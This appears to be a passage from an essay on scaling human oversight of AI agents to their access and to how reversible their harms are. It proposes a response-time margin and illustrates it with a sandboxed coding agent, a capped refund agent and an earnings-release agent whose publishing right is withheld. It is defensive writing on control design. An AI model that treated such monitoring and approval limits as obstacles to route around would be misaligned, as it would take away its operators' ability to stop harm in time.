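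Monitoring can help only if people can detect a problem and stop the agent before the harm becomes permanent. Bridges and colleagues usually want the time allowed for an operator's response to be no more than half the time available before an accident, and the same margin seems sensible for agents. When people can't respond that quickly, they need a control that works before the agent acts.

Judging agents by their access instead of their purpose matters because the AISI agents had a harmless purpose but could reach anyone on the internet. The rule is a starting point that nobody has tested in an experiment. Haddon similarly described his scheme as an aid to judgement, not a formula for particular cases. Three examples show how the rule would work.

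When a coding agent fixes bugs in a copy of a company's software, inside a sandbox with no passwords or internet access, the company can discard any bad change. It should therefore spend its oversight effort on maintaining the sandbox and reviewing the finished code, since approving each command would add very little. If someone later gives the agent a password for the live system, the company has to classify the task again, even if the work hasn't changed.

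Another agent can issue 40 refunds an hour, each up to $50. One wrong refund does little harm, but a repeated mistake could cost $2,000 an hour, and the company may not get the money back. If the company is willing to lose $1,000, it has 30 minutes to respond, or 15 with the safety margin. It could monitor refunds closely during the day and, when nobody is available at night, have software stop the agent once refunds reach $1,000. A person would approve only refunds above $50. Requiring approval for every refund would produce 320 prompts in an eight-hour day, mostly for small, legitimate payments.

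The third agent prepares a public company's quarterly results for release to the press. A wrong figure could mislead investors within seconds, and no correction could fully undo the effect, so monitoring after publication would come too late. The agent doesn't need permission to publish the announcement in order to write it, so the company should withhold that permission. A finance director can check the figures against the company's accounts and publish the announcement personally. This last-moment human decision is worth the effort even if it takes two hours, because it happens only four times a year.
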